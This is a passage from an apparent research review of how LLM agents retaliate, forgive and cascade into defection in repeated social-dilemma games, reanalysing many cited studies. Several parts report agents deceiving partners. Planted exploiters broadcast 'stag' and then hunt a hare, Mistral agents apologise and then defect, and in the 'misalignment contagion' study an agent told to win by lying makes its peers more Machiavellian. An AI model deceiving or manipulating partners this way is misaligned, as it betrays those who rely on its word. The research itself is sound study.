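Affonso's round-by-round figures suggest that the "grudge-holders" do return to cooperation. A grim-trigger player never cooperates again once it starts defecting, so its cooperation rate over a fixed set of games cannot rise from one round to the next. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 55.7% in round three to 65.6% in round five, so it must have switched from defecting to cooperating in at least six of its 61 games. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same in at least six of 72 games between rounds two and five. Some of these games are not Prisoner's Dilemmas, so a return to the cooperative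 option may not always mean forgiveness, but it does show that grim trigger doesn't describe everything these models did.

The last round also makes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro look less responsive to cooperation, and less forgiving, than they were earlier in the game. Neither model ever cooperated in round ten, whatever its opponent had done before, and that round supplies a ninth of the moves that follow an opponent's move.

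### Responding to a partner or repeating oneself

An agent may also keep defecting because it tends to repeat its own last move. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated this tendency from reciprocity in 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas between pairs of agents running the same model. To do this, they looked at the four possible combinations of the two players' previous moves.

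The table shows how often three types of player cooperate in each case. The last column gives the number of times, invented for this example, that each case occurs in 100 rounds for the player that mostly repeats itself.

| Own last move, partner's last move | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Repeats own move 90% of the time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 100% | 100% | 90% | 40 |
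| Cooperated, defected | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10 |
| Defected, cooperated | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| Defected, defected | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40 |

The repeating player ignores its partner, yet Affonso's cut-offs would class it as a moderate reciprocator, the same type as GPT-4o Mini. This is because Affonso's two probabilities take into account only the partner's last move. The partner cooperated in 50 of the 100 rounds, and the player then cooperates 36 + 1 = 37 times, or 74%. The partner defected in the other 50, and the player then cooperates 9 + 4 = 13 times, or 26%.

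The mistake arises because the two players' moves usually match, so the partner's last move predicts the player's own last move well. The moves may match because both players run the same model with similar prompts, or because the partner is playing tit-for-tat and copying the player. Holding the player's own last move fixed avoids the mistake. Whatever the partner did, the player cooperates 90% of the time after its own cooperation and 10% of the time after its own defection.

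Write p for the probability of cooperating in each case, with the player's own last move as the first letter and the partner's as the second. Han and colleagues' two measures are then

reciprocity = ½[(p_CC − p_CD) + (p_DC − p_DD)]

persistence = ½[(p_CC − p_DC) + (p_CD − p_DD)].

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. The repeating player has a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 0.8. Grim trigger has a value of 0.5 for both, because it cooperates only if both players have cooperated.

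| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

Persistence was higher than reciprocity for all five models, though only narrowly for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the five still responded to their partners in the expected direction; the exception was Qwen3, which had negative reciprocity. Han and colleagues warn against measuring reciprocity by subtracting p_DC from p_CD. That difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, which is positive for every model in the table, so it would make all five seem to reward defection.

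However, the persistence figures probably overstate how much an agent's last move influences its next one. Han and colleagues told some agents that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish, and the estimates pool both groups. If half the agents always cooperated and half always defected, the pooled data would show a persistence of 1 even though no agent was responding to its own past moves.

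This matters most for Qwen3, which cooperated far more when told it was selfish. Suppose half its agents cooperated 80% of the time and the other half 8%, close to the averages, with each move independent of the last. Pooled, the agents would cooperate 73% of the time after cooperating and 21% after defecting, a persistence of about 0.5, compared with the measured 0.75. The gap between personas was less than half as large for Grok 4.20, so it explains much less of that model's persistence.

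The third case, in which the player defected and the partner cooperated, matters most for forgiveness. GPT-4 was in this position in every round of its game with the program from round three on. We would expect it to defect again whether it was holding a grudge, exploiting the program or just repeating its last move. The second case, in which the player cooperated and the partner defected, helps to identify repetition, because a player that mostly repeats itself would usually keep cooperating. Affonso's models almost never did, so their retaliation was probably a real response to the defection. Where they failed to return to cooperation, they could still have been repeating themselves.

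Han and colleagues also found that Grok 4.20's average cooperation varied between 27% and 91% depending on the constant by which they multiplied all the payoffs, even though this scaling leaves the incentives unchanged. A rate of forgiveness measured with one set of payoffs may therefore not hold for another.

### A betrayal followed by a concession

The program in GPT-4's game returned to cooperation but never made up for its defection. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested a partner that did make up for defecting. Their agents ran on Gemini Pro and played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. When two firms produce x₁ and x₂, the first earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). Each firm earns 25 if both act selfishly and produce 5, but about 28.1 if both limit their output to 3.75.

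Within five rounds, the two agents learned to limit their output. In round six, the researchers made one of them raise its output to 5.625, the most profitable response to a partner producing 3.75. The other agent raised its own output to 5. In round seven, the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation and forgiveness. The retaliation was mild and may not have been punishment. Against an output of 5.625, a firm that cares only about its own profit would produce about 4.7, so most of the increase was in the agent's own interest. Producing 5 instead reduced its profit by only 0.1.

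The agent's return to cooperation is more informative. If it expected its partner to keep producing 2.5, its most profitable choice was to produce 6.25. It produced 3.75 instead, giving up about a sixth of the profit it could have made. GPT-4, by contrast, kept taking the higher payoff after its partner had gone back to cooperating.

Still, this is a single trajectory, and the prompt may have encouraged it. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print is for another game in the paper, but it tells agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits them. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, the test shows that they can follow a tit-for-tat policy, not that they adopt one on their own. Cooperation also broke down near the end of a run without the betrayal, when one agent produced 4.5 in round nine and the most profitable amount in round ten.

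### Apologies and compensation

Agents that can communicate can also apologise to end retaliation. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both agents chose one more move. Both agents in a pair always ran the same model.

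The table covers cases in which one agent had defected against a cooperator and then apologised. In a second experiment, the defector could also take over some of the victim's penalty points as compensation. The victim's decision to cooperate is the measure of forgiveness.

| Model | Defector cooperates after a free apology | Victim cooperates after a free apology | Apologies with compensation, out of 30 trials | Victim cooperates after compensation |
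|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 | 3% |

After a free apology, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always cooperated if they had been the defector, but did so much less reliably if they had been the victim. The usual difficulty for these two models was therefore getting the victim to trust the apology. A victim that defects at this point exploits a partner that has just returned to cooperation, which can restart the conflict.

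Mistral's victims had better reason for caution, since the defector cooperated in only about half the cases. Mistral's agents also apologised after being exploited themselves. In one condition, where the agents knew only the last outcome, both apologised and then defected in all 30 such trials.

When a Claude agent defected, its victim cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% of the time without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time, leaving too few cases without an apology to compare. The difference for Claude doesn't show that apologies increase cooperation. The defector chose whether to apologise, and whatever led it to do so, such as the payoffs or the history in the prompt, may also have made the victim more willing to cooperate, since both agents had the same model and much of the same information.

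The results for compensation have the same problem. Every victim cooperated after GPT-5.5 or Gemini paid compensation, but only one of GPT-5.5's apologies came without compensation, so there is almost nothing to compare its results with. For Gemini, victims often defected when the apology came without compensation. With Claude, both agents cooperated less often with compensation (3 of 14 trials) than without it (9 of 16). Mistral's defectors paid every time, but only 1 of 30 victims cooperated.

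Larger payments might partly explain why some victims cooperated. In this game, a lone defector gets a penalty of 0 and its victim gets 10, so a transfer of 5 makes their penalties equal. Gemini's transfers averaged exactly 5 and GPT-5.5's 4.4, compared with 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Mistral. But this evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four models that also differ in many other ways. A better test would assign apologies and payments at random and have the same victim respond to each.

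The results after mutual defection are more encouraging. Tit-for-tat and grim-trigger players in this state keep defecting unless noise interrupts them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then cooperated, without compensation. Claude's agents cooperated 79% of the time after apologising and 51% when they had not. Mistral again differed, cooperating 49% of the time after an apology and 94% without one.

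### When agents stay unforgiving

How often Gemini 3.1 Pro forgives a defection depends heavily on the setting, so an estimate from one kind of game doesn't describe how it always behaves. In Affonso's silent ten-round games, it cooperated after a defection only 0.4% of the time. In the study by Ufeoshi and colleagues, it cooperated in nearly half of the cases after an apology and in all eight after compensation. The apology can't explain the whole difference, because Affonso's agents also knew which round would be the last, while those of Ufeoshi and colleagues made only one further move.

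Unforgiving play is most likely when agents know the game will end soon and the partner offers no explanation or concession. GPT-4's ten-round game had most of these features, and telling GPT-4 that mistakes were possible was enough to change the outcome. Mistral Large 3 is the main exception among the recent models. When a partner defected against it, it seldom cooperated afterward, even if the partner apologized or paid. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates with anyone, so in a group it would act as an exploiter rather than as a conditional cooperator that has stopped cooperating.

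Nobody has yet varied the horizon, the explanation and the partner's concession separately for the same model. One small improvement to GPT-4's original game would be to have the partner defect once and then play tit-for-tat. An agent that never returned to cooperation would then lose points, so exploitation could no longer explain its behaviour. Running the game with a known end and again with an uncertain one would show how much of the remaining defection comes from the approaching last round.

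## How does retaliation spread through a group?

An agent that retaliates in a public goods game hurts the other contributors as well as the defector. Suppose four players each have one point and the multiplier is 2, the value Willis and colleagues use. Each contributed point then returns half a point to every player. If everyone contributes, each player ends the round with 2 points. If one player defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the three contributors get 1.5 each. If nobody contributes, each player gets 1.

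Suppose one of the three contributors now withholds its point to retaliate against the defector. Each of the other three players loses half a point, so two thirds of the harm falls on the two who are still contributing. The retaliator gains half a point, and both its move and its earnings are the same as if it had decided to free-ride.

The other players may not know who defected. In the games of Willis and colleagues, a player sees only how many opponents contributed in the previous round. If that number falls from two to one, the player that stopped contributing could be a retaliator, a new exploiter or one that made a mistake. A threshold rule treats all three the same way, so retaliation against one player can set off retaliation against others.

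### One defector and three threshold players

Suppose player X always defects, while A, B and C all follow the same threshold rule, CC(m). Each of these three has three opponents, including X, so at most two of its opponents ever contribute. If A was going to contribute in round 4, noise makes it withhold its point. The table shows how many of A, B and C contribute.

| Round | CC(3) | CC(2) | CC(1) |
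|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (A's slip) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under CC(3), all three players stop in round 2, because each needs three contributing opponents and has seen two. Under CC(2), they tolerate X but not a second non-contributor. When A slips in round 4, B and C each see only one opponent contribute, so they withhold in round 5. A saw both of them contribute in round 4, so it contributes again in round 5 and gets 0.5 points while everyone else gets 1.5. In round 6 it stops too. Without X, four CC(2) players would have ignored the same slip, since the other three would each still have seen two opponents contribute.

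CC(1) players recover immediately. If two of them slipped in the same round, they would recover in two rounds. But X exploits them for the whole game.

Over 20 rounds without any slips, X earns 50 points against CC(1) players and 21.5 against CC(3) players, compared with 40 if all four players had cooperated. Only the stricter rule, CC(3), makes exploitation unprofitable, but A, B and C each earn less under it, 20.5 points compared with 30 under CC(1). X's own defection lowers the group's total from 8 points per round to 7, and retaliation under CC(3) lowers it from 7 to 4, so the cascade causes three quarters of the loss.

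Some rules avoid both outcomes. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) analyses one of them, All-or-None, under which a player cooperates only after a round in which all members cooperated or all defected. If A, B and C start by cooperating and follow this rule, they contribute in every other round, because they cooperate again after each round in which everyone defects. X then averages 1.75 points, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The others average 1.25, which is better than permanent defection but worse than if they kept contributing while X defected.

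### The thresholds that models write

Willis and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on which rules models choose. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies for the public goods game, the common-pool game and a collective-risk game, in which a group avoids a disaster only if enough members contribute. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using the words altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and half for a "Selfish" one, using individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. They collected 128 strategies per word for each model in each game, or 9,216 in total. They replaced strategies whose code failed to run but kept those with poor strategic logic, since bad reasoning was part of what they wanted to measure.

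They then computed a behavioural fingerprint for each program. In a four-player game, zero to three opponents can contribute in each round, so a player can have seen 4 histories after one round, 16 after two and 4,096 after six. A seven-round game therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 situations in which a player must move. Because some programs make random choices, the researchers ran each program 30 times through every possible history and recorded how often it cooperated in each situation. They reduced these 5,461 numbers to two dimensions that capture about 70% of the variation, and compared the average position of each model's strategies with reference rules such as CC(1) and CC(3).

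Gemini's Collective strategies for the public goods game were closest to CC(3), while Claude's and GPT's were closer to CC(1). If the models played exactly these strategies, three Gemini players would stop contributing in the second round of the example above, while three Claude or GPT players would keep contributing and let X exploit them.

The prediction for Gemini is probably too pessimistic. The last round accounts for 4,096 of the 5,461 situations, or three quarters of the fingerprint, and Gemini's Collective strategies often defect in that round, unlike those of the other two models. The program that Willis and colleagues print as closest to Gemini's average is the one described earlier, which has an even chance of resuming cooperation in every round but the last. In a group of four, it keeps contributing as long as two opponents do, so it would tolerate X. Averaged over all histories,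 it contributes half the time in rounds two to six, as CC(2) does, but only a quarter of the time in round seven, as CC(3) does. Its fingerprint can therefore resemble CC(3)'s even though it tolerates one defector.

The printed programs for Claude and GPT would also tolerate X. Claude's program contributes if at least half its opponents did. If only one of three opponents contributed, it contributes 70% of the time, and if none did, 25%. GPT's program contributes if at least two of the four players, including itself, contributed in the previous round. The table shows what would happen if A, B and C all used the same program and one of them slipped, ignoring any special behaviour in the last round.

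| Program printed for | Rounds until A, B and C all contribute again |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 2 on average |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | about 30 on average |

Gemini's program would usually take longer to recover than the 20 rounds of the game that Willis and colleagues used, although it looks forgiving. A player that resumes contributing while either of the others is still withholding sees too few contributors and stops again. Cooperation resumes only when all three happen to contribute in the same round. GPT's program would recover from one slip immediately, but two simultaneous slips would leave one contributor, and everybody would then defect for the rest of the game. Claude's program can always recover, because it sometimes contributes even when nobody else did.

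An actual group would contain different programs, and the Collective strategies for this game varied widely. A single CC(3) player would cause two CC(2) players to defect within two rounds of its first defection, but two CC(1) players would keep cooperating. The strategies also depended on the wording of the request. When Willis and colleagues asked Gemini for a "collective" strategy, the results were almost as close to its Selfish strategies as to its other Collective ones.

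### How agents respond to each other during play

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that choose each move afresh respond to others at all. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If contributions total less than 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. Splitting the target equally requires 2 units per player per round. One player was a language model that could see everyone's contributions, and the other five followed a fixed script.

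When partners always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the five models. The probability of catastrophe and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5%. So most of the models responded to the other players, but only one clearly did so by giving back what it received. The table shows how many units each model contributed before the outcome was settled, which takes about six rounds with either type of partner.

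| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much more to generous partners than to stingy ones, as a conditional cooperator would. The other four models gave less to generous partners than to stingy ones. This makes some sense in a game with a target, because a group needs more from a player when the others give little. Agents that make up for a shortfall in this way wouldn't produce a cascade, though the same models might well reciprocate in an ordinary public goods game.

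A group can fail even without retaliation. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen3-235B agent with five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. The Gemini agents contributed exactly what was needed, so there was no surplus to cover the gap, and the game ended before anyone could respond.

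*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* gives an example closer to a cascade. A Llama 4 model controlled 625 agents on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. An agent had to make the same move against all four, so punishing one neighbour also hurt the other three. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. On average, agents cooperated in 29% of rounds, compared with 37% for people in the same experiment.

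Agents were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, and this effect was often stronger than it was in people. After an agent had defected, however, it was less likely to cooperate the more its neighbours had cooperated, so cooperative neighbours were not enough to bring it back. Cooperation levelled off, so any cascade stopped before it reached everyone. The researchers chose this model out of nine because its overall cooperation was closest to the human data, so it may not be typical.

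### Groups without a planted exploiter

If agents retaliate against even small shortfalls, cooperation should decline in groups that contain no deliberate exploiter. Cooperation did decline over ten rounds in the three-player public goods games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, from a starting level of about 40% to 60%. The games used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all now old, with 6 to 10 runs per condition. Each player could contribute 10 units, and the multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so a contributor lost about 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units on its contribution after receiving its share of the return. Cooperation was generally higher with larger multipliers.

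The agents knew which round would be the last, so the decline in cooperation may not be retaliation. That knowledge is less able to explain why cooperation fell more steeply in the first few rounds in Vietnamese than in English, since the games had the same length. The paper suggests that the models interpreted early free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese, though the language might also have changed their behaviour regardless of what the others did. When the prompts told agents to be cooperative, some kept contributing until late in the game while others withheld, whereas a full cascade would have ended with everyone withholding.

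In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds, with 30 runs for each of eleven open-weight models, most of them small. Average contributions fell for only one model, stayed the same for three and rose for seven. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, contributed 55% of its endowment in the first round and 97% in the last. In the same game, the contributions of a coded conditional cooperator modelled on human behaviour fell from 48% to 7%, an average drop of about a fifth per round.

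Contributions therefore do not always decline in groups of language models. The two studies differ in their models, prompts, group sizes and payoffs, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Bin Tareaf's groups also contained no planted exploiter, and contributions that rise without one might still collapse when one is present.

Bin Tareaf also tested a more precise form of retaliation, in which agents could see what each player had contributed and pay to take points away from particular players. This usually increases contributions among people, but it reduced final-round contributions for four of the nine models that could be compared and did not significantly increase them for any. Contributions tended to fall most for the models that spent most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found no gain from punishment, and describes agents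 that punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before there was anything to retaliate for.

### Groups with a planted exploiter

Chen and colleagues found that cooperation was lower throughout a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma when the population included agents instructed to defect. But their cooperation rate includes the defectors' own moves, so it would have been lower even if the other agents hadn't reacted.

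*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) looked at changes in the other agents. Three copies of a model talked and played for five rounds in a Prisoner's Dilemma or one of two similar games. In some groups, all three had a default prompt that described them as competitive players. In others, one had the default prompt, one was told to value cooperation and the well-being of others, and one was told to win by any means, including lying. Before and after each game, the researchers gave agents with the default prompt yes-or-no questionnaires about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that fit each trait.

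| Model | Agreeableness, all default | Agreeableness, mixed group | Machiavellianism, all default | Machiavellianism, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |

Chang and colleagues call this misalignment contagion. It was strong in two of the four models and weak or absent in the other two. Some of the change occurred even without a malicious player, so the game or the instruction to compete must have caused part of it. The difference between groups with and without a malicious player is better evidence of the other players' effect than the total change.

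These are changes in questionnaire answers, and the results don't show whether an agent with a higher Machiavellianism score later defected more. The researchers also measured only the default agent, so they can't say whether it passed the change on to other agents, which a cascade would require.

The rules of these games also make a cascade less likely, because each player chooses a separate move for each opponent. In one printed transcript, player 1 defects against a Llama agent in the first round. The agent tells player 1 not to do it again, player 1 replies "No promises", and the agent then defects against player 1 while still cooperating with player 2. Player 2 loses nothing and has no reason to retaliate. In a public goods game, the Llama agent could not have punished player 1 without hurting player 2.

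An exploiter can also adapt to the group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen agents always defected when they played only with each other, but a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds. The Qwen agent could change its behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about exploiters that never change theirs.

### Agents that keep cooperating after a betrayal

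*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used an exploiter that could not adapt. Four agents played a five-round Stag Hunt. Each player got 10 points if all four cooperated by hunting the stag. A player that hunted a hare always got 3, and a player that hunted the stag while anyone else hunted a hare got nothing. Before each round, every agent broadcast one word. The exploiter was a script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare.

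After an exploiter's first betrayal, the other agents cooperated about 38% of the time on average. Their cooperation rates over the five rounds were 98%, 43%, 43%, 27% and 38%. Without an exploiter, cooperation stayed between 85% and 98%. The paper reports that about half of the other agents kept cooperating after they had detected the betrayal, but that figure is an average over all five rounds, including the first, when nobody had yet been betrayed.

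Models also varied widely around the average. Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 hunted hares for the rest of the game in every trial. Qwen2.5 72B did so in only 2 of 15 trials and Llama 3.3 70B in 3 of 13. When the researchers changed the line-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o also switched permanently in every trial, though GPT-4o had often hunted hares from the first round.

Once an agent knows that one player will always hunt a hare, hunting the stag is certain to earn nothing. Switching is then the best reply, and it does no further harm to those still hunting the stag, who would get nothing anyway. Permanent switching here should therefore not be read as a grudge, or continued cooperation as useful forgiveness. In round five of one trial, a Qwen agent noted that another player had hunted a hare in every previous round, but still chose the stag because the others' messages sounded cooperative.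 The models that tended to switch earned 2.42 points a round, while those that tended to persist earned 0.45.

Cooperation could also break down without an exploiter. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that they could see messages only from their two neighbours, individual cooperation fell to 35%. It stayed at 100% when they hid the same messages without telling the agents. However, the version that announced the restriction also asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, which may have caused much of the drop.

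An exploiter that hunted a hare only half the time gives a better test of a cascade, because cooperation could still succeed. This exploiter earned 2.64 points a round and the other agents 2.37, which is the 11% advantage the paper reports. The difference is well within the margin of error. The exploiter was also worse off than agents in groups without an exploiter, which earned 8.0 points a round.

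The other agents' cooperation fell from 97% in the first round to 62% in the second, then to 50% and finally 48%. Hunting the stag is worthwhile for an agent if the chance that all three other players will hunt it is above 30%. Because the exploiter joins in half the time, the chance that both remaining agents will hunt the stag must be above 60%. At the first-round rate of 97%, it easily is, so the stag is the better choice even for an agent that knows about the exploiter. At the second-round rate of 62%, the chance is only 38% if the two agents choose independently, and a hare becomes the better choice.

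The agents that stopped cooperating after the first betrayals gave the rest a good reason to stop too. A cascade would work this way, but we can't tell from El Mir and colleagues' results whether later switches were responses to these agents or to further betrayals by the exploiter. Cooperation did not fall to zero, probably because some models kept hunting the stag whatever the others did.

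## How many exploiters does it take, and does group size matter?

Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that one uncooperative agent in a group of four was usually enough to destroy the shared resource in GovSim. A public goods game has no stock to run out, so the other players can keep contributing however many exploiters there are. But if the multiplier is k, contributors earn less than if nobody contributed once fewer than 1/k of the members contribute. With a multiplier of 2, this happens when more than half the group free-rides. This threshold is only a benchmark, because each player could earn more by defecting at any point.

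### One free-rider or two

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* studies groups of five agents playing the Hierarchical Game, a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 to which the researchers can add messages, elections and a manager with the power to punish. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and its prompt tells it to maximise its own earnings. If all five contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens a round. If one contributes nothing, the other four earn 25.6 each, which is still more than the 20 they would keep if nobody contributed. If two contribute nothing, the other three earn only 19.2 each.

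The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, all older than the best current models. In groups of a single model whose agents could not exchange messages, Qwen agents contributed nothing and Grok agents very little, so these two are the potential exploiters. The researchers then formed mixed groups whose agents could exchange messages but had no manager. One group had four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, and each of the others contained five of the six models.

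| Group without a manager | Moves with a contribution above zero | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude, one Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All models except Qwen | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All except Gemini | 90.0% | 12.5 |
| All except DeepSeek | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All except Grok | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All except GPT-4o | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| All except Claude | 80.5% | 12.9 |

The researchers count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so the first column can hide large differences in how much agents contribute. Silent groups of Claude agents, for instance, had a cooperation rate of 100% but contributed only half their tokens.

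In the four mixes that contained both Qwen and Grok, these two models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20. But the groups did not collapse, and the results show little sign of a cascade. Each mix made 200 moves over two games. In the mix without Grok, 29 of these moves were zero contributions. Qwen made 40 moves, so it could have been responsible for all 29. The average contribution in this mix was 17.1, so the other 171 moves must have been contributions of nearly the full 20. If the zeros were all Qwen's, the other four models kept contributing almost everything to a group with a persistent free-rider.

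The same is true of the mix without GPT-4o, where Qwen and Grok could have made all 32 zero contributions. In the remaining three mixes with both models, agents that contributed gave only about 14 to 16 tokens on average. We can't tell from the averages whether the other agents cut back in response to the free-riders or the group settled on a lower amount from the start.

The paper concludes that a cooperative majority can keep one defector in check but not two, but its results only partly support this. The mix without Grok had only one of the two defectors, yet its cooperation rate was about the same as in the mixes with both. The most successful Qwen group differed from the others in that its other four members were all Claude agents. The researchers did not test Qwen with four copies of any other model, so it is unclear whether Claude was especially good at persuading Qwen or whether four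 agents with the same habits found it easier to agree.

Two games per mix are also too few for differences of 5 or 10 percentage points to mean much. The researchers ran the silent single-model groups in two batches with the same rules, and Gemini's cooperation rate was 96% in one and 55.5% in the other. DeepSeek's was 64% and then 97%.

### Messages and managers

Messaging alone made the supposed exploiters contribute much more. In groups of Grok agents without a manager, the average contribution rose from 0.4 tokens in silence to 19.0 when agents could send both public and private messages. Qwen's average rose from zero to 5.7 tokens, and its agents contributed in 62% of moves. Claude's contributions doubled to 19.9, while GPT-4o's stayed at 10. Private messages on their own helped less, and Gemini agents contributed less with them than in silence (3.3 tokens compared with 5.6).

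The Claude group with one Qwen agent could also talk, so the fair comparison is with Qwen groups that could talk, not the silent ones that never contributed. Qwen still contributed much more among Claude agents, but the difference is smaller than the gap between the two headline figures.

A manager can see what each agent contributed, whereas the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, with each token taking three from the target, and up to another 10 on rewards. With an elected manager, all six mixes reached cooperation rates of 99% to 100%, with average contributions of 14.85 to 19.85 tokens. Agents could send messages both with and without a manager, so this is reasonable evidence that the manager helped.

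The paper's comparison for single-model groups is weaker. Cooperation among Grok agents rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one, but only the managed groups could exchange messages. Messages alone had already raised Grok's cooperation to 95%. Qwen groups cooperated in 62% of moves with messages alone and in 56% to 76% with a manager, so a manager running the same model added little or nothing.

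Qwen workers cooperated more under a manager from another model. Their cooperation reached 91% to 95% under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, although the managers spent nothing on punishments or rewards. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the manager may have talked the workers into contributing. Testing four Qwen agents and one Claude agent without a manager would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this. With two Qwen agents and three Claude agents, cooperation reached only 80% to 92%, even under an elected manager.

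### Five defectors among 104 agents

In a large population, a few exploiters' own moves can account for only a small part of any decline in cooperation. Chen and colleagues instructed five of their 104 agents to defect throughout a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. With GPT-5.5, the defectors' presence lowered the population's cooperation rate from 95.4% to 83.0%. If the five never cooperated, the other 99 must have cooperated in about 87.2% of their moves. The defectors' own moves therefore explain about 4.6 of the 12.4 percentage points, and a change in the other agents' behaviour explains the rest. With GLM-4.7, the overall rate fell from 77.9% to 65.4%, and by the same calculation the other 99 must have cooperated in about 68.7% of their moves.

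Some of that change may be retaliation against the defectors, which would hurt nobody else in a two-player game. If partners met at random, an ordinary agent played a defector in about 5% of its games. Defecting in all of those games would lower GPT-5.5's cooperation rate from 95.4% to about 90.8%, still well above the observed 87.2%. The remaining gap suggests that ordinary agents also defected more against one another.

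The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash support the same conclusion. Its average payoff with the defectors present was 1.538 points per move, more than 30% lower than without them, a loss of at least 0.66 points. With random partners, only about 9% of games included a defector. Even if all of those games went from full cooperation to mutual defection, the average would fall by only 0.19 points, so most of the loss must have come from games between ordinary agents.

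This is among the better evidence that defection can spread beyond those who meet the exploiter, but it depends on how the simulation matched agents. Chen and colleagues also report averages over three runs without saying how much the runs varied. Reporting the games between ordinary agents separately would show whether they defected against each other too.

Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of defectors in this game, but in a simulated banking crisis they varied the number of extremists, agents that always expressed the most extreme panic. On a seven-point scale, the average shift towards panic was 2.80 with one extremist and 2.83 with either five or ten. One extremist may be enough to cause this shift, or the agents might have panicked anyway, which would also explain why adding more extremists made almost no difference. The researchers can't tell which, because they measured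 the shift from ratings taken before the agents interacted and had no comparison in which the agents discussed the crisis without an extremist.

### Groups of 4 to 256

Willis and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how group size and the number of Selfish agents matter. They formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from the Collective and Selfish strategies that each model had written, and played 200 games of 20 rounds for every possible split between the two types. A Selfish strategy isn't necessarily an exploiter, because many contribute when enough others do.

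The outcome measure is welfare efficiency, which runs from 0 for the lowest total payoff the game allows to 1 for the highest. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, it equals the share of moves that are contributions. If Collective agents always contributed and Selfish agents never did, efficiency would fall linearly as the share of Collective agents fell. A sudden drop means agents are reacting to one another.

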